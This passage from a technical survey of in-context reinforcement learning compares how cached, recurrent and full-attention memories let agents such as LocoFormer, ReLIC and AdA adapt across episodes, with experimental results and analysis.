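With 6 layers and segments of 128 steps, as in LocoFormer, attention can cover up to 7 × 128 = 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps per second. Only the last step of a segment has this full reach, while the first reaches 769 steps, counting itself.

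The limit exists because information moves up a layer each time it crosses into a new segment, so after N crossings it reaches the top layer and can go no further. A recurrent network like the one in RL² feeds its state back in at the same layer and has no such limit, though it may lose information sooner in practice.

An agent can sometimes get around the limit by gathering the evidence again. Every time it reaches cell 6, it adds a new record of the goal to its context. A walking robot likewise gets new information about its body with every stride. The limit matters more when the agent saw something useful once, long ago, and has not returned to it.

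### Why relayed information fades

An action can depend on at most the last 18 seconds, but the network can attend directly to much less. The last step of a segment attends to 255 earlier steps, or about 5 seconds, and the first step attends to only 128. The network can use older information only if it copied that information into a later step's activations while it could still attend to it, and kept it in a form that a higher layer can use. Like a recurrent network, it must select what to pass on before later steps show what is relevant.

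*LT2* (2026) estimates the loss with a simple model. A transformer layer adds whatever its attention has collected to its own input, an arrangement called a residual connection. Suppose the input makes up a fraction α of the result. Each hop then multiplies the surviving influence by 1 − α. Covering a distance d takes at least d/w hops if each layer sees w steps, so

$$\text{influence} \;\le\; (1-\alpha)^{\,d/w}.$$

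With α = 0.95, the influence falls to 1% at a distance of about 1.5 windows, and extra layers don't help. For LocoFormer's 255-step window, that distance would be just under 8 seconds instead of 18. This estimate is rough because it is based on evenly spread attention, whereas a trained network can concentrate attention on the relevant entry.

MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* also puts the useful reach at about one window, however many layers are stacked. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), however, describes a reach that grows with the number of layers, though far less than proportionally, and is weighted towards recent steps.

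Results with language models are more mixed. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) tested five models with a cache that held 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and dropped the oldest entry whenever a new one was added. LocoFormer's cache works the same way when it runs on a robot. Each model read a secret code followed by filler text, then had to pick the code from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the code's own entry had just dropped out of the cache, Qwen 0.5B picked correctly 32% of the time, Qwen 3B 47%, Llama 8B 82%, Mistral 7B 97% and Muse Glimmer 100%.

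In a second version of the test, the code lay up to ten tokens outside the final window. At that distance Mistral scored 89% and Glimmer 96%, while Llama fell to 56% and both Qwen models scored close to chance. With the whole text available, all the models were nearly perfect. Mistral and Glimmer are the only two of these models designed with a limited attention window. DeLise and Cromelin suggest that training with such a window may teach a network to pass information on, but they have not tested this. If so, LocoFormer should benefit, because it trained with a cache. However, ten tokens beyond a 512-token window is a very short distance compared with several whole segments.

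Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022), in *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, trained Transformer-XL to copy a sequence of symbols, dividing the same task into more and more segments, with a cache one segment long. With up to six segments, average accuracy dropped by as much as 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With nine, it was close to that of a network without a cache. Their own design did better on copying. It adds a few special entries that the network rewrites in each segment and passes to the next. But copying is a demanding test because the network must reproduce every symbol. When the task was to recall only one item from a list, Transformer-XL did almost as well as the new design with up to four segments and better with five.

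The cache does help with ordinary text, where much less information has to be retained. Dai and colleagues estimated how far back additional context still improved predictions on the hardest tenth of examples. The distance was about 700 words for Transformer-XL and 300 for the same network without the link between segments.

### Making the network learn from reward

Dai and colleagues built Transformer-XL to predict text, where the training data contain the right answer at every position. Reinforcement learning provides a much weaker signal, and at first the network failed to learn from it. In *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019) trained several networks on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in 3D worlds. On a scale where a random agent gets 0 and a human gets 100, an LSTM scored 99.3 and plain Transformer-XL 5.0.

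Their first change was to move the normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard size. If f is the attention or feed-forward part of a layer, the old and new orders are

$$x' = \mathrm{Norm}\big(x + f(x)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x' = x + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))\big),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In the old order, every layer alters everything that passes through it. In the new one, x has a clear path from the bottom of the network to the top. If f gives values near zero at the start of training, the present observation arrives at the policy almost unchanged, and the agent begins as one without memory. Parisotto and colleagues think this helps because many tasks require an agent to react sensibly before memory is of any use. A robot that can't yet walk gains nothing from remembering where it has been. The new order alone raised the score to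 107.0.

The second change replaced the addition with a gate like the one in a gated recurrent unit:

$$x' = (1 - z) \odot x + z \odot \hat{h}.$$

Here ĥ is a candidate computed from x and the output of f, and z sets its share of the layer's output. A built-in offset makes z small at first. With Parisotto and colleagues' offset of 2, z starts at about 0.12 if the other terms are near zero, so each layer passes on about 88% of its input. The gated network, called GTrXL, scored 117.6. Some of that gain came from size, because the gates more than doubled the number of weights. A version with fewer weights than plain Transformer-XL scored 111.5, still well above the LSTM's score.

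Parisotto and colleagues also used a task much like the corridor. The agent looks for an apple in a maze. Each time it finds the apple, it is moved to a random place while the apple stays where it was. They trained each network with 25 settings, and only GTrXL reached human performance within two billion steps. Training broke down in 16% of the runs with reordered normalisation alone and in none of the GTrXL runs.

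Cached memory can fail even with gates. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* that GTrXL often fails when a new cue must replace an old one, while an LSTM performs better. Gates are also not always necessary, since Liu and colleagues describe LocoFormer's layers as standard transformer layers.

### LocoFormer: one policy for many bodies

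Engineers usually train a separate walking policy for each robot and give it a memory of a few tenths of a second. Liu and colleagues wanted one policy that could control a robot it had never encountered, without a description of its body. They generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, with or without wheels, and varied their joints, masses, motor control strength and many other properties. None of the generated robots copies a real one. Some of the real robots used for testing also have designs outside the generator's rules. The Berkeley Humanoid, for example, has two tilted hip axes on each leg, while the generated two-legged robots have at most one.

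All the robots share one list of possible joints, and each uses the entries it needs. The policy sees past states and actions but not past rewards. It doesn't need the rewards because the aim is always to move at the commanded speed without falling, wasting effort or damaging the motors. The policy only has to work out what body it is controlling, which it can infer from how the robot moves.

LocoFormer has the same lifetime objective as RL², except that the number of episodes with each robot is random. Liu and colleagues drew a random practice time, let the robot restart after each fall until that time ran out, and then gave it a final episode. They began training with short episodes and little practice time, then lengthened both. This training took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for one robot.

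They then tested LocoFormer on ten simulated versions of real robots, each in 1,000 environments with rough ground and varied physical properties. The score is the robot's progress towards a target, from 0 to 1. They compared LocoFormer with three other policies. The first was a GRU, a type of recurrent network, trained in the same way. The second was a transformer that received the geometry of the robot's body but had a context of only 64 steps, or about 1.3 seconds at LocoFormer's control rate. The third was trained directly on the test robot, so its score is a rough upper limit. The table shows seven of the robots and the average over all ten.

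| Robot | LocoFormer at once | LocoFormer after 5 s | GRU | Short context, given geometry | Trained on this robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 (two legs) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GR1 (two legs) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Berkeley Humanoid (two legs) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| TRON1 (two legs, no ankles) | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| A1 (four legs) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
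| Spot (four legs) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| TRON1 on wheels | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Average of all ten | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

### How much the memory contributes

Most of the robots have little room to improve, so five seconds of practice raises the average only slightly. TRON1 alone accounts for about two fifths of that gain because it falls before the policy has adapted. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, TRON1 falls in its early attempts and walks by the fourth.

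Five seconds is 250 steps, almost exactly the span LocoFormer can attend to directly, so the whole practice period is still in the cache when the scored attempt starts. The improvement is good evidence for memory across resets, but it doesn't depend on relaying information over the full 18 seconds.

The comparison with the short-context policy is harder to interpret because that policy has a much shorter memory but also receives a description of the body, which LocoFormer doesn't get. An accurate description should help, in which case the gap of 0.18 understates the value of a long memory. But a network that relies on a description may also do badly when the body is unlike any it has trained on, and then some of the gap isn't due to memory. Much of the gap comes from TRON1, where the short-context policy scores 0.07. Without that robot, the averages are about 0.97 for LocoFormer and 0.86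 for the short-context policy. On A1, the short-context policy is slightly ahead of LocoFormer's first attempt. Liu and colleagues don't report results for a LocoFormer limited to 64 steps with no description of the body, which would isolate the effect of memory length, or for one with a mask at every reset, which would show what earlier episodes add.

The GRU's low score can't be due to a limit on how far back its memory extends, since its hidden state can in principle carry information from any earlier step. It did worst on two-legged robots, scoring below 0.1 on four of the five, and best on wheeled ones. Training one recurrent network to balance so many different bodies may be harder, but the evidence is one comparison on one kind of task.

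Two further measurements suggest that LocoFormer identifies the body as it moves. Liu and colleagues doubled the range of physical variation used in training and tested the robots in six-second attempts. All four body types stayed upright longer after more practice. They also recorded the second layer's activations while the policy controlled four kinds of humanoid. The activations were similar in the first second but formed separate clusters by the fifth, even though the input did not include the robot's identity.

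### Trials on real robots

Liu and colleagues ran the same policy, without retraining or tuning it, on four real robots: the humanoids G1 and H1, and the four-legged Go2 with and without wheels. They also made the four-legged robots walk upright on their hind legs. They then changed the robots' bodies in ways that training had not covered. When they locked one knee of a walking Go2, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs within two or three seconds. When they locked a robot's wheels, it switched from rolling to stepping, and it went back to rolling when they released them. Another robot took a few unsteady steps on stilts before it found a stable gait.

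Adaptation was slowest when a robot's lower legs were cut off. The robot stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds (a caption in the paper says tens of seconds) before it began to swing its thighs widely enough to move forward. By then, the model could no longer attend directly to the moment when the legs were cut. This may not have mattered, because each failed step provided new evidence about the shortened legs.

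In one trial, the robot stood on two legs with no ankle motors, touching the ground at a single point, and fell before the policy could adapt, so it could learn only from earlier episodes. Liu and colleagues kept the cache when they restarted the robot, so the next attempt could draw on the record of the fall. On the third attempt the robot walked steadily, and it stayed up when they pushed it or added weight. These trials are demonstrations without success rates, so they don't show how often a robot recovers this way. Attempts this short suit this kind of memory because several can fit into the five seconds that the policy reads directly. If a robot walked for ten seconds before falling, the beginning of that attempt would no longer be in the cache.

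## Full attention over many episodes: what earlier episodes add

Liu and colleagues didn't test LocoFormer without access to earlier episodes. Elawady and colleagues ran that test on a different problem, in which a robot searches unfamiliar houses for small objects. Their agent, ReLIC (Reinforcement Learning In Context), has full attention over its whole lifetime. They compared it with a copy that could attend only to the current episode, and with agents that used the RL² and Transformer-XL memories. ReLIC's success rate rose from 23% to 43% over 15 episodes. None of the other agents improved.

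### Small objects in an unfamiliar house

The task uses a simulated robot with a camera on its head and 20 types of household object, such as apples, bowls and tuna cans. Software scatters 30 to 40 objects over random surfaces in a furnished house, then removes any that would not count as found even if the robot were right in front of them, leaving about 22 on average. In each episode, the robot starts in a random place and receives the name of one type of object to find. It can move 25 centimetres forward, turn or tilt its camera by 30 degrees, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 2 metres of such an object with at least ten pixels of it in view, and fails if it hasn't found one after 500 steps.

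The house and its objects stay the same throughout a lifetime, but the target changes from episode to episode. The agent therefore can't repeat a route that worked, as it could in the corridor. Earlier episodes help it only if it remembers what it passed while looking for something else. Objects are placed randomly, so knowing where people usually keep apples doesn't help, and none of the 12 test houses appears among the 37 training houses.

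The robot also measures its position from where it started the current episode. A bowl's coordinates therefore change after every reset, so the agent has to recognise places from its camera images before it can use its records of earlier episodes. Like LocoFormer, the network doesn't receive past rewards, and it doesn't need them because it is told its target in each episode.

Besides the success rate, Elawady and colleagues report a measure of path efficiency called SPL (success weighted by path length):

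$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i^{*}}{\max(\ell_i,\ \ell_i^{*})}.$$

S is 1 for a successful episode and 0 for a failure, ℓ is the length of the robot's path, and ℓ* is the length of the shortest possible path. An agent that finds the target half the time and always walks twice as far as necessary scores 0.25.

### Updating before the lifetime ends

ReLIC trains with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm that alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and updating the weights. For ordinary object search, with one episode at a time, PPO training typically runs 32 simulators in parallel and updates the weights after 128 steps in each. It needs about 50,000 updates, or 200 million steps across all simulators.

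An agent must train with a long context to be able to use one. If PPO updated the agent only after a whole lifetime of 4,096 steps, the 32 simulators would produce about 130,000 steps per update, and 50,000 updates would take more than 6 billion steps. With lifetimes of 64,000 steps, the total would be around 100 billion.

Elawady and colleagues instead update the weights many times within a lifetime, which they call partial updates. With their usual settings, an update follows every 256 steps:

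1. After 256 steps, the network learns from those 256 steps.
2. After 512 steps, the network reads all 512 again, but training adjusts the weights only for the decisions in the last 256. The same happens after 768 steps, 1,024 steps and so on.
3. After 4,096 steps, a sixteenth and final update counts the decisions of the whole lifetime.
4. The software clears the context and puts every simulator at the start of a new lifetime.

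The network must reprocess the whole context at each update because its stored keys and values were computed with the old weights. This takes extra computation but no extra experience. It also trains the network on contexts of many lengths, from almost nothing to a full lifetime.

Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2024) had already trained long-context transformers in *AMAGO* using a different method, off-policy learning, which can reuse experience from older versions of the policy. Elawady and colleagues call AMAGO the work most similar to theirs, but note that it mainly dealt with compact observations, not camera images.

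RL² maximises reward over the agent's lifetime, whereas Elawady and colleagues define ReLIC's objective as the expected return of an episode. Even if later episodes did count, ReLIC's discount of 0.99, which Duan and colleagues also used for RL², would reduce the value of rewards several hundred steps away to almost nothing. Training therefore gives the agent almost no reason to explore for the benefit of a later episode. It learns about the house as a by-product of searching for the current target.

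### Attention sinks and shuffled episodes

In ordinary attention, the weights on past steps always add up to one, even when none of those steps is relevant. This is a particular problem early in a search, when the context may hold nothing but views of empty rooms. Elawady and colleagues add an artificial entry to each attention layer, with a key $k_0$ and a value $v_0$ that can be learned in training. They call this Sink-KV. If $s_j$ is the score of past step j and $s_0$ the score of the artificial entry, the layer returns

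$$\frac{e^{s_0} v_0 + \sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{e^{s_0} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 irrelevant steps, each with a score of 0. Without the sink, the layer returns the average of their values, which is noise. With a sink whose score is 10, the sink takes about 96% of the weight. The main version of ReLIC fixes the sink's value at zero and learns only its key, so the output is close to zero. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel with their own queries, keys and values. In one head, all the weight went to the sink during the first episode of a lifetime and moved to real observations in later episodes.

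To save computation, Elawady and colleagues tested the sinks in a set of smaller houses called ReplicaCAD, where success rates are higher. After 200 million training steps, the agent with sinks reached 90% success and the one without them less than 40%. Fixing both the key and the value at zero worked about as well as learning them. A head's ability to ignore the past seems to matter more than the exact contents of the sink.

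The last part of the method shuffles the older episodes in the context after each update. The agent spends a long time in the same house, and shuffling gives it more varied contexts to learn from. Shuffling is also reasonable here because a view of the kitchen is equally informative whether it comes from the second episode or the ninth. Without shuffling, the final success rate in the smaller houses was 3 percentage points lower. Order matters for some other methods. *VLRLA* (2026), which adapts robot policies that follow language instructions, keeps recorded episodes in sequence so that the network can learn how behaviour improves with experience.

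### The comparison

Elawady and colleagues trained all agents for 500 million steps, with three random seeds each, and tested them on 10,000 sequences of episodes. Training contexts were about 4,000 steps long and test contexts about 8,000. The table shows success rates.

| Agent | What it can use | First episode | After 15 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLIC | Every step of the lifetime | 23% | 43% |
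| ReLIC with single-episode attention | Current episode | About 20% | No gain, at most 22% |
| Single-episode transformer | Current episode | About 20% | 22% |
| Transformer-XL | 256 cached steps directly, about 1,000 through its layers | About 10% | No gain |
| RL² | Hidden state | About 10% | Lower than at the start |

ReLIC's SPL rose from 0.07 to 0.188. The other agents stayed between 0.025 and 0.075 throughout.

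The copy of ReLIC with single-episode attention is the best control because it differs only in its attention mask. It has the same network, sinks, partial updates and amount of training. The plain single-episode transformer is a weaker control because it also trains without partial updates. In the first episode, when there are no earlier episodes to attend to, ReLIC and its masked copy performed about equally well. After 15 episodes they were at least 21 points apart, and that gap is the effect of cross-episode attention.

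The masked copy also trained with its mask, which makes the test fairer than blocking a finished agent's memory. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tried both methods on an agent that carries a short summary of its past. On a card-counting task, the trained agent did much worse with its summary erased than an agent trained without one. An agent that relies on its memory may not have learned to act without it, so blocking the memory can exaggerate what the memory adds.

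*Memo* (Gupta, Yadav et al., 2025) repeated the comparison with ten random seeds and replaced the training data, because the original set had only 333 arrangements of objects. The new set had 11,100, with fewer objects in each house so that the agent couldn't rely on guessing. The agent with full attention again improved clearly over its lifetime, and the version with single-episode attention again did much worse.

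### Why the cached and recurrent agents did badly

The comparison doesn't establish that cached and recurrent memories are unable to support this kind of learning. Both agents were at about 10% in the first episode, half the rate of the transformers that could read only the current episode. Missing information from earlier episodes can't explain that gap, because the first episode has none before it. The gap arose because these agents had learned to search badly even within a single episode.

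Transformer-XL also had a much shorter reach than ReLIC. Its cache held 256 steps, about half of a full-length episode, and its four layers could relay information over 4 × 256 = 1,024 steps. Elawady and colleagues also tried a cache of 1,024 steps without gating, which would have extended the reach to about 4,000, but training became unstable. Their main Transformer-XL agent had gating inside the feed-forward layers, whereas Parisotto and colleagues stabilised training with a gate around each layer. Because the comparison with ReLIC changed both the reach and the type of memory, it can't tell us whether a stable Transformer-XL with a reach of 4,000 steps would have matched full attention. AdA's success with Transformer-XL on other tasks is another reason for caution.

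The RL² agent had a hidden state of 512 numbers and updated its weights every 256 steps. If gradients stopped at those updates, as they usually do in this set-up, training could not directly reward the network for storing something in one episode and using it several hundred steps later. The test also lasted about twice as long as a training lifetime, and Duan and colleagues had already seen an RL² agent get worse when it ran for more episodes than it had trained on.

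*StateLinFormer* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a fixed-size memory can work for navigation in houses. Chen, Zhong and colleagues trained two versions of a network with linear attention, which keeps its past in a matrix of constant size, to imitate expert routes. The versions had identical architectures, but one started every training batch with an empty memory and the other carried its memory over from the previous batch. Gradients stopped at the batch boundary in both. Each agent then had to find a series of targets in houses it had never seen, for up to 5,000 steps per house. The version trained with a carried-over memory found 58% of its targets and improved as its context grew. The other found 42% and did not improve with a long context. This shows that training can determine whether a compact memory is useful, but it doesn't prove that RL² could have learned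 the same thing from reward, because imitation gives a network a correct action at every step.

In a simpler grid world, Wang, Xue and colleagues used the same learning algorithm to train agents with different types of memory. Each agent repeatedly tried to find a hidden key and then a hidden door. Success rates rose from about 15% on the first attempt to above 80% on the ninth with both full attention and a recurrent network. The flat curve of RL² in Elawady and colleagues' houses therefore reflects that agent and task rather than a general limit of recurrent memory.

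### Access to the past is not enough

Full attention alone didn't produce ReLIC's improvement either. When Elawady and colleagues removed only the partial updates in the smaller houses, first-episode success fell by 40 points and the in-context gain fell from 25 points to 5. This is partly because the agent received one weight update per lifetime instead of sixteen. But the masked copy received all sixteen updates and had no in-context gain. In these experiments, the agent needed both access to earlier episodes and enough updates to learn how to use them.

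How much each part matters depends on the task. Partial updates mattered in Dark Room, where an episode lasts 100 steps, but not in Miniworld, a simple 3D environment with 50-step episodes. Sinks helped in Miniworld, where the agent sees images, but not in Dark Room, where it sees only its cell.

The ability to learn from earlier episodes also appeared late in training. After 52 million and 157 million steps, Elawady and colleagues' agent did no better in later episodes than in the first. Between 262 million and 367 million steps, its first-episode success rose by only 2 points, but its success after 15 episodes rose by 10. This order is plausible, because an agent that can't yet cross a room or recognise a bowl can make little use of memories of a house.

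Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Mem-X* that an agent without suitable training can make poor use of earlier episodes even when it has access to them. They built navigation tasks whose instructions refer to the past, such as going back to a bench from an earlier episode before stopping beside a blanket. They tested existing agents, most of which use memory mainly within one episode. For one of these, JanusVLN, they kept the transformer cache intact between episodes. On the hardest tasks, JanusVLN reached the final destination 28.0% of the time but visited the required places on the way in only 5.7% of cases. A recurrent agent did even worse, stopping immediately when they carried its hidden state into the next episode, so they had to clear the state.

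Shi and colleagues also added a separate module that recognises familiar places, aligns old and new coordinates, and looks up objects on a map. With it, JanusVLN completed 28.7% of the hardest tasks correctly. *VTM-Nav* (2026) takes a similar approach to object search, using a scene memory that persists between episodes while the weights stay fixed. Such systems have a built-in procedure for using past experience, whereas ReLIC has to learn one from reward.

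### Lifetimes longer than those in training

Elawady and colleagues next let their best agent's context grow to 32,000 steps, after training it for a billion steps with contexts of about 4,000. At ten actions per second, 32,000 steps is almost an hour of experience. The agent's success rate stayed above 50% after the 20th episode and passed 55% after 80.

Gupta and colleagues' full-attention agent improved only up to about 10,000 steps, 2.5 times its training length, and then declined. Their training houses were different, and their main comparison used agents trained for 700 million steps, not one selected agent trained for a billion. No experiment separates the effects of these differences, so the figure of 32,000 looks more like what a good run can achieve than what one should expect.

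Training on longer contexts is more dependable. After Gupta and colleagues trained their agent for another 500 million steps with a context length of 16,384, its performance held steady to at least 32,000 steps. Elawady and colleagues trained a separate model with contexts of 64,000 steps, still updating it every 256 steps, or about 250 times per lifetime. Its success rate kept rising over 175 episodes.

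A longer record isn't always an advantage. Wang, Xue and colleagues trained agents on 500-step lifetimes in the key-and-door world, then ran them for 4,000 steps in the same room. In the last 500 steps, the agent with full attention opened 28.2 doors, while an agent with a fixed-size summary opened 46.0. Both had ample time to learn where the key and the door were, so the full-attention agent didn't lack information. But by the end its context was eight times longer than any it had trained on, whereas the other agent's summary had stayed the same size.

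The memory and time needed to choose an action also rise with every step. By step 32,000, Gupta and colleagues' full-attention agent used 546.5 megabytes of graphics memory and took 10.1 milliseconds to choose an action. Their own design, which replaces each block of 256 steps with 32 summary entries, needed 51.8 megabytes and 5.3 milliseconds, and its success rate was 7.5% higher on average. So an agent can benefit from its earlier episodes without keeping every step of them. Deleting the oldest steps is riskier. When Gupta and colleagues let the full-attention agent keep only its latest 6,000 steps, its performance dropped sharply. This may be partly because they didn't renumber the remaining steps, which left the agent with unfamiliar position numbers.

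### Experience from another agent

ReLIC trained only on its own experience, but it can also use expert demonstrations. Elawady and colleagues filled its context with recordings of an expert taking the shortest path to random objects in an unseen house, then tested ReLIC on finding a new target. Its success rate was 5 percentage points higher after 16 demonstrations than after 16 episodes of its own.

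Elawady and colleagues call this few-shot imitation learning. But the target is new, so the agent can't succeed by copying a recorded route. It has to use the recordings to learn about the house, just as it uses its own past. Expert recordings are probably more informative because the expert passes more target objects and wanders less.

Smaller versions of ReLIC were also compared with published results for other methods in Dark Room and Miniworld. The strongest of these methods was the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns from recorded interactions. In Dark Room, ReLIC averaged a return of 32 in its first episode, while the other methods averaged less than 2. ReLIC reached 89 after 10 episodes, and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer reached 75 after 39. In Miniworld, ReLIC started at 30 and reached 42 after two episodes, while the Decision-Pretrained Transformer needed 14 episodes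 to reach 42.

Much of this lead is in the first-episode score, which earlier episodes can't affect. In Dark Room an agent can find the goal during its first 100 steps and collect reward there for the rest of the episode, so an agent that searches well already earns a high return. Elawady and colleagues also took the competitors' numbers from an earlier paper's figures instead of rerunning those methods. The results show that ReLIC works in environments other than houses, but they are weaker evidence about the value of cross-episode attention than the comparison with the masked copy.

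### Better routes, and the objects it still misses

Over successive episodes, ReLIC found objects more often and took more direct routes to them. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average path efficiency of successful episodes, which rose from about 0.30 in the first episode (0.07 / 0.23) to 0.44 after 15 episodes (0.188 / 0.43). Even then, its routes were typically about twice as long as necessary.

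The agent also learned about objects it wasn't looking for. Elawady and colleagues varied how late in a lifetime each type of object first became the target. The agent was more successful with types that became targets later, even though all its earlier searches had been for something else. To see where this knowledge might come from, they gave the agent 19 episodes in a house and then set each of the 20 types as its target in turn. One attention head shifted its weight to past images that contained the new target, often from several places in the house. This doesn't prove that the agent acts on those images, but it is consistent with the rise in success.

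When Elawady and colleagues gave the agent the same type of target for 19 episodes in a row, it improved on every type, but it still had trouble finding strawberries and tuna cans. Memory of earlier episodes can't help much if the agent walked past a strawberry without recognising it. Even the expert that followed the shortest path to a known object succeeded only about 80% of the time, because furniture often blocked its view of the target when it arrived.

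## Training on many tasks: when the ability appears and how far it carries

ReLIC needed access to its earlier episodes and enough weight updates to learn how to use them. The training tasks matter too, because a network that can store the answer to every training task in its weights gains little from learning how to find answers. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) was the first very large-scale test of this idea, with a pool of 25 billion training tasks. Later experiments with randomly generated worlds suggest that agents trained on such variety can handle more tasks but take longer to adapt to each one.

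### Recognising an old task or learning a new one

Suppose that in every training lifetime, the corridor's goal is in either cell 2 or cell 6. Under the best policy, the agent walks right to cell 6 and, if the goal isn't there, walks back to cell 2. This takes 4 steps on average in the first episode. In later episodes the agent goes straight to the goal in 2 steps, so it clearly improves in context. But if the goal is in cell 7, the agent turns back one step too early, because it has learned to use its history only to choose between the two goal cells from training.

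*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) calls this "task identification" and distinguishes it from learning that also works on new tasks. The experiment trained transformers with different random seeds and numbers of tasks, all based on images of handwritten digits. Almost all runs fell into two groups. In one, the network memorised the training tasks or learned to recognise them, which became harder as the number of tasks grew. In the other, which appeared from about 6,000 tasks, the network reached a lower training error with a solution that also worked on new tasks.

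Memorisation and the general solution seem to be separate solutions rather than two stages of one. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), one intervention sped up memorisation when there were few tasks but had no effect on how fast the general solution appeared when there were many. Another delayed the general solution without changing memorisation.

More training doesn't make up for too few tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes a theoretical model whose error on a small training set falls almost to zero while its error on new tasks rises. With a large enough training set, both errors fall. The number of tasks needed grows with the input dimension.

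All three works concern networks that learn from correct answers. An agent that learns from reward also needs tasks whose observations don't reveal the solution. Otherwise it can ignore its history, as in Smirnov and colleagues' windy grid world. The tasks must share enough structure that one search strategy works on many of them. And an untrained agent must sometimes earn a reward by luck, or it has nothing to learn from.

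### A 3D world with hidden rules

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* generates AdA's tasks from a small set of parts. Each task has a landscape, objects in four shapes and three colours, a goal such as holding a black cube, and rules for how objects change. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other.

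The task generator first picks a goal and then builds a chain of rules that the agent has to trigger in the right order to produce the objects it needs. It then adds as many as ten objects the solution doesn't need, and dead-end rules that can destroy necessary objects and make the episode unwinnable. Finally, it hides some of the information, which may be a whole rule, the identity of an object, or what two objects have to do for a rule to take effect. Even with tight limits on the number of objects and rules, the generator can produce at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks.

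AdA sees the world through a low-resolution camera. It also receives the goal, the visible parts of the rules, its previous action and reward, and the time and number of episodes left. An episode lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps, and a training lifetime has one to six episodes. Each reset returns everything to its starting place and randomizes only the direction the agent faces, so a plan that worked once will work again. AdA earns reward for as long as the goal is satisfied, so a faster solution earns more.

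In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent has to hold a black cube, but there isn't one at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right combination of objects, and another destroys the objects needed for it. With only one or two episodes, AdA tries combinations and either creates the cube or destroys the objects it needs. With more episodes, it goes to the correct objects sooner and takes shorter routes. Its score in the last of eight episodes is close to that of a version of AdA whose weights were trained further on the test tasks.

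### Choosing tasks at the edge of ability

Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent anything. The Adaptive Agents Team tried two ways of selecting better ones. The first, no-op filtering, runs AdA ten times on a new task and compares its scores with those of a policy that does nothing. The task enters training only if doing nothing scores poorly, AdA succeeds in no more than about half its runs, and AdA's scores vary.

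The second method, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks on which AdA's predictions of its own reward are furthest off. At each step the error is

$$\left|\,r_t + \gamma\, v_{t+1} - v_t\,\right|,$$

where v is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come. A new task replaces the archived task with the smallest error if its own error is larger. Only errors in the last episode of a lifetime count. An agent that is still exploring will often be surprised, but surprises in the last episode suggest that it hasn't mastered the task despite having had time to adapt.

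Both methods led to much higher scores than random task selection, in the first episode and later ones. Prioritised replay did best, especially when AdA had many episodes. Both methods selected simple tasks at first and more complex ones as AdA improved, although neither was designed to select for complexity.

AdA's curriculum still depends on a generator that supplies goals. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) instead trains an in-context learner on goals that the system finds for itself. A second agent explores each environment first and earns reward for reaching situations that would be hard goals for the learner. A goal's difficulty is how often the learner fails to reach it in the last few episodes of a lifetime, so early failures don't count. A third network predicts this difficulty, and the system then picks goals of medium difficulty.

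Unlike AdA, the learner isn't told the goal and must discover it from rewards. Pappalardo tested the learner in a simplified grid version of AdA's world, where it explored and adapted better than agents trained from scratch or with other curricula, including on new goals, rules and maps.

### A smaller teacher

AdA's largest version had a transformer with 265 million weights. Trained from scratch, it did much worse than a transformer with 23 million. The Adaptive Agents Team solved this by training the smaller network first and using it as a teacher. For the first 4 billion steps, the large network chose its own actions, but an extra term in its objective pushed its action probabilities towards the teacher's for the same history. After that, the large network clearly outperformed the small one.

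The teacher can be as large as the student. A 23-million-weight student beat a teacher of its own size, even when the comparison counted the teacher's training as part of the student's. A further round of teaching helped less. The team suspects that networks form poor internal representations early in training and that a teacher helps a new network avoid them.

AdA follows the RL² scheme, with Transformer-XL memory in place of a recurrent network. During training, the agent also learns to predict its rewards and actions a few steps ahead. Hoppmann and Scholz describe AdA as a transformer version of VariBAD, which would mean that it computes an explicit probability distribution over tasks, but the AdA paper describes no such component.

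### What AdA gained from more episodes

AdA improved on over 80% of 1,000 test tasks. The generator that made the training tasks also made these, but their landscapes and combinations of goals and rules were absent from training. Scores rose most in the second episode and kept rising up to 13 episodes, more than twice the longest training lifetime. A separately trained version improved on almost 90% of cooperative tasks for two players. Two copies of it learned to divide the work and did much better than one copy with a partner that acted at random.

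Learning to adapt didn't lower AdA's first-episode score compared with single-episode training, perhaps because AdA doesn't give up early reward to explore. Its first-episode score was almost the same whether AdA had one episode or eight, although it knew how many were left. The Adaptive Agents Team points out that seeking reward from the start may be the best policy in these tasks, where trying to reach the goal is often also how an agent discovers the rules. But AdA may also have the weakness that Norman and Clune found in RL², since its training counted reward from every episode and discounted later reward.

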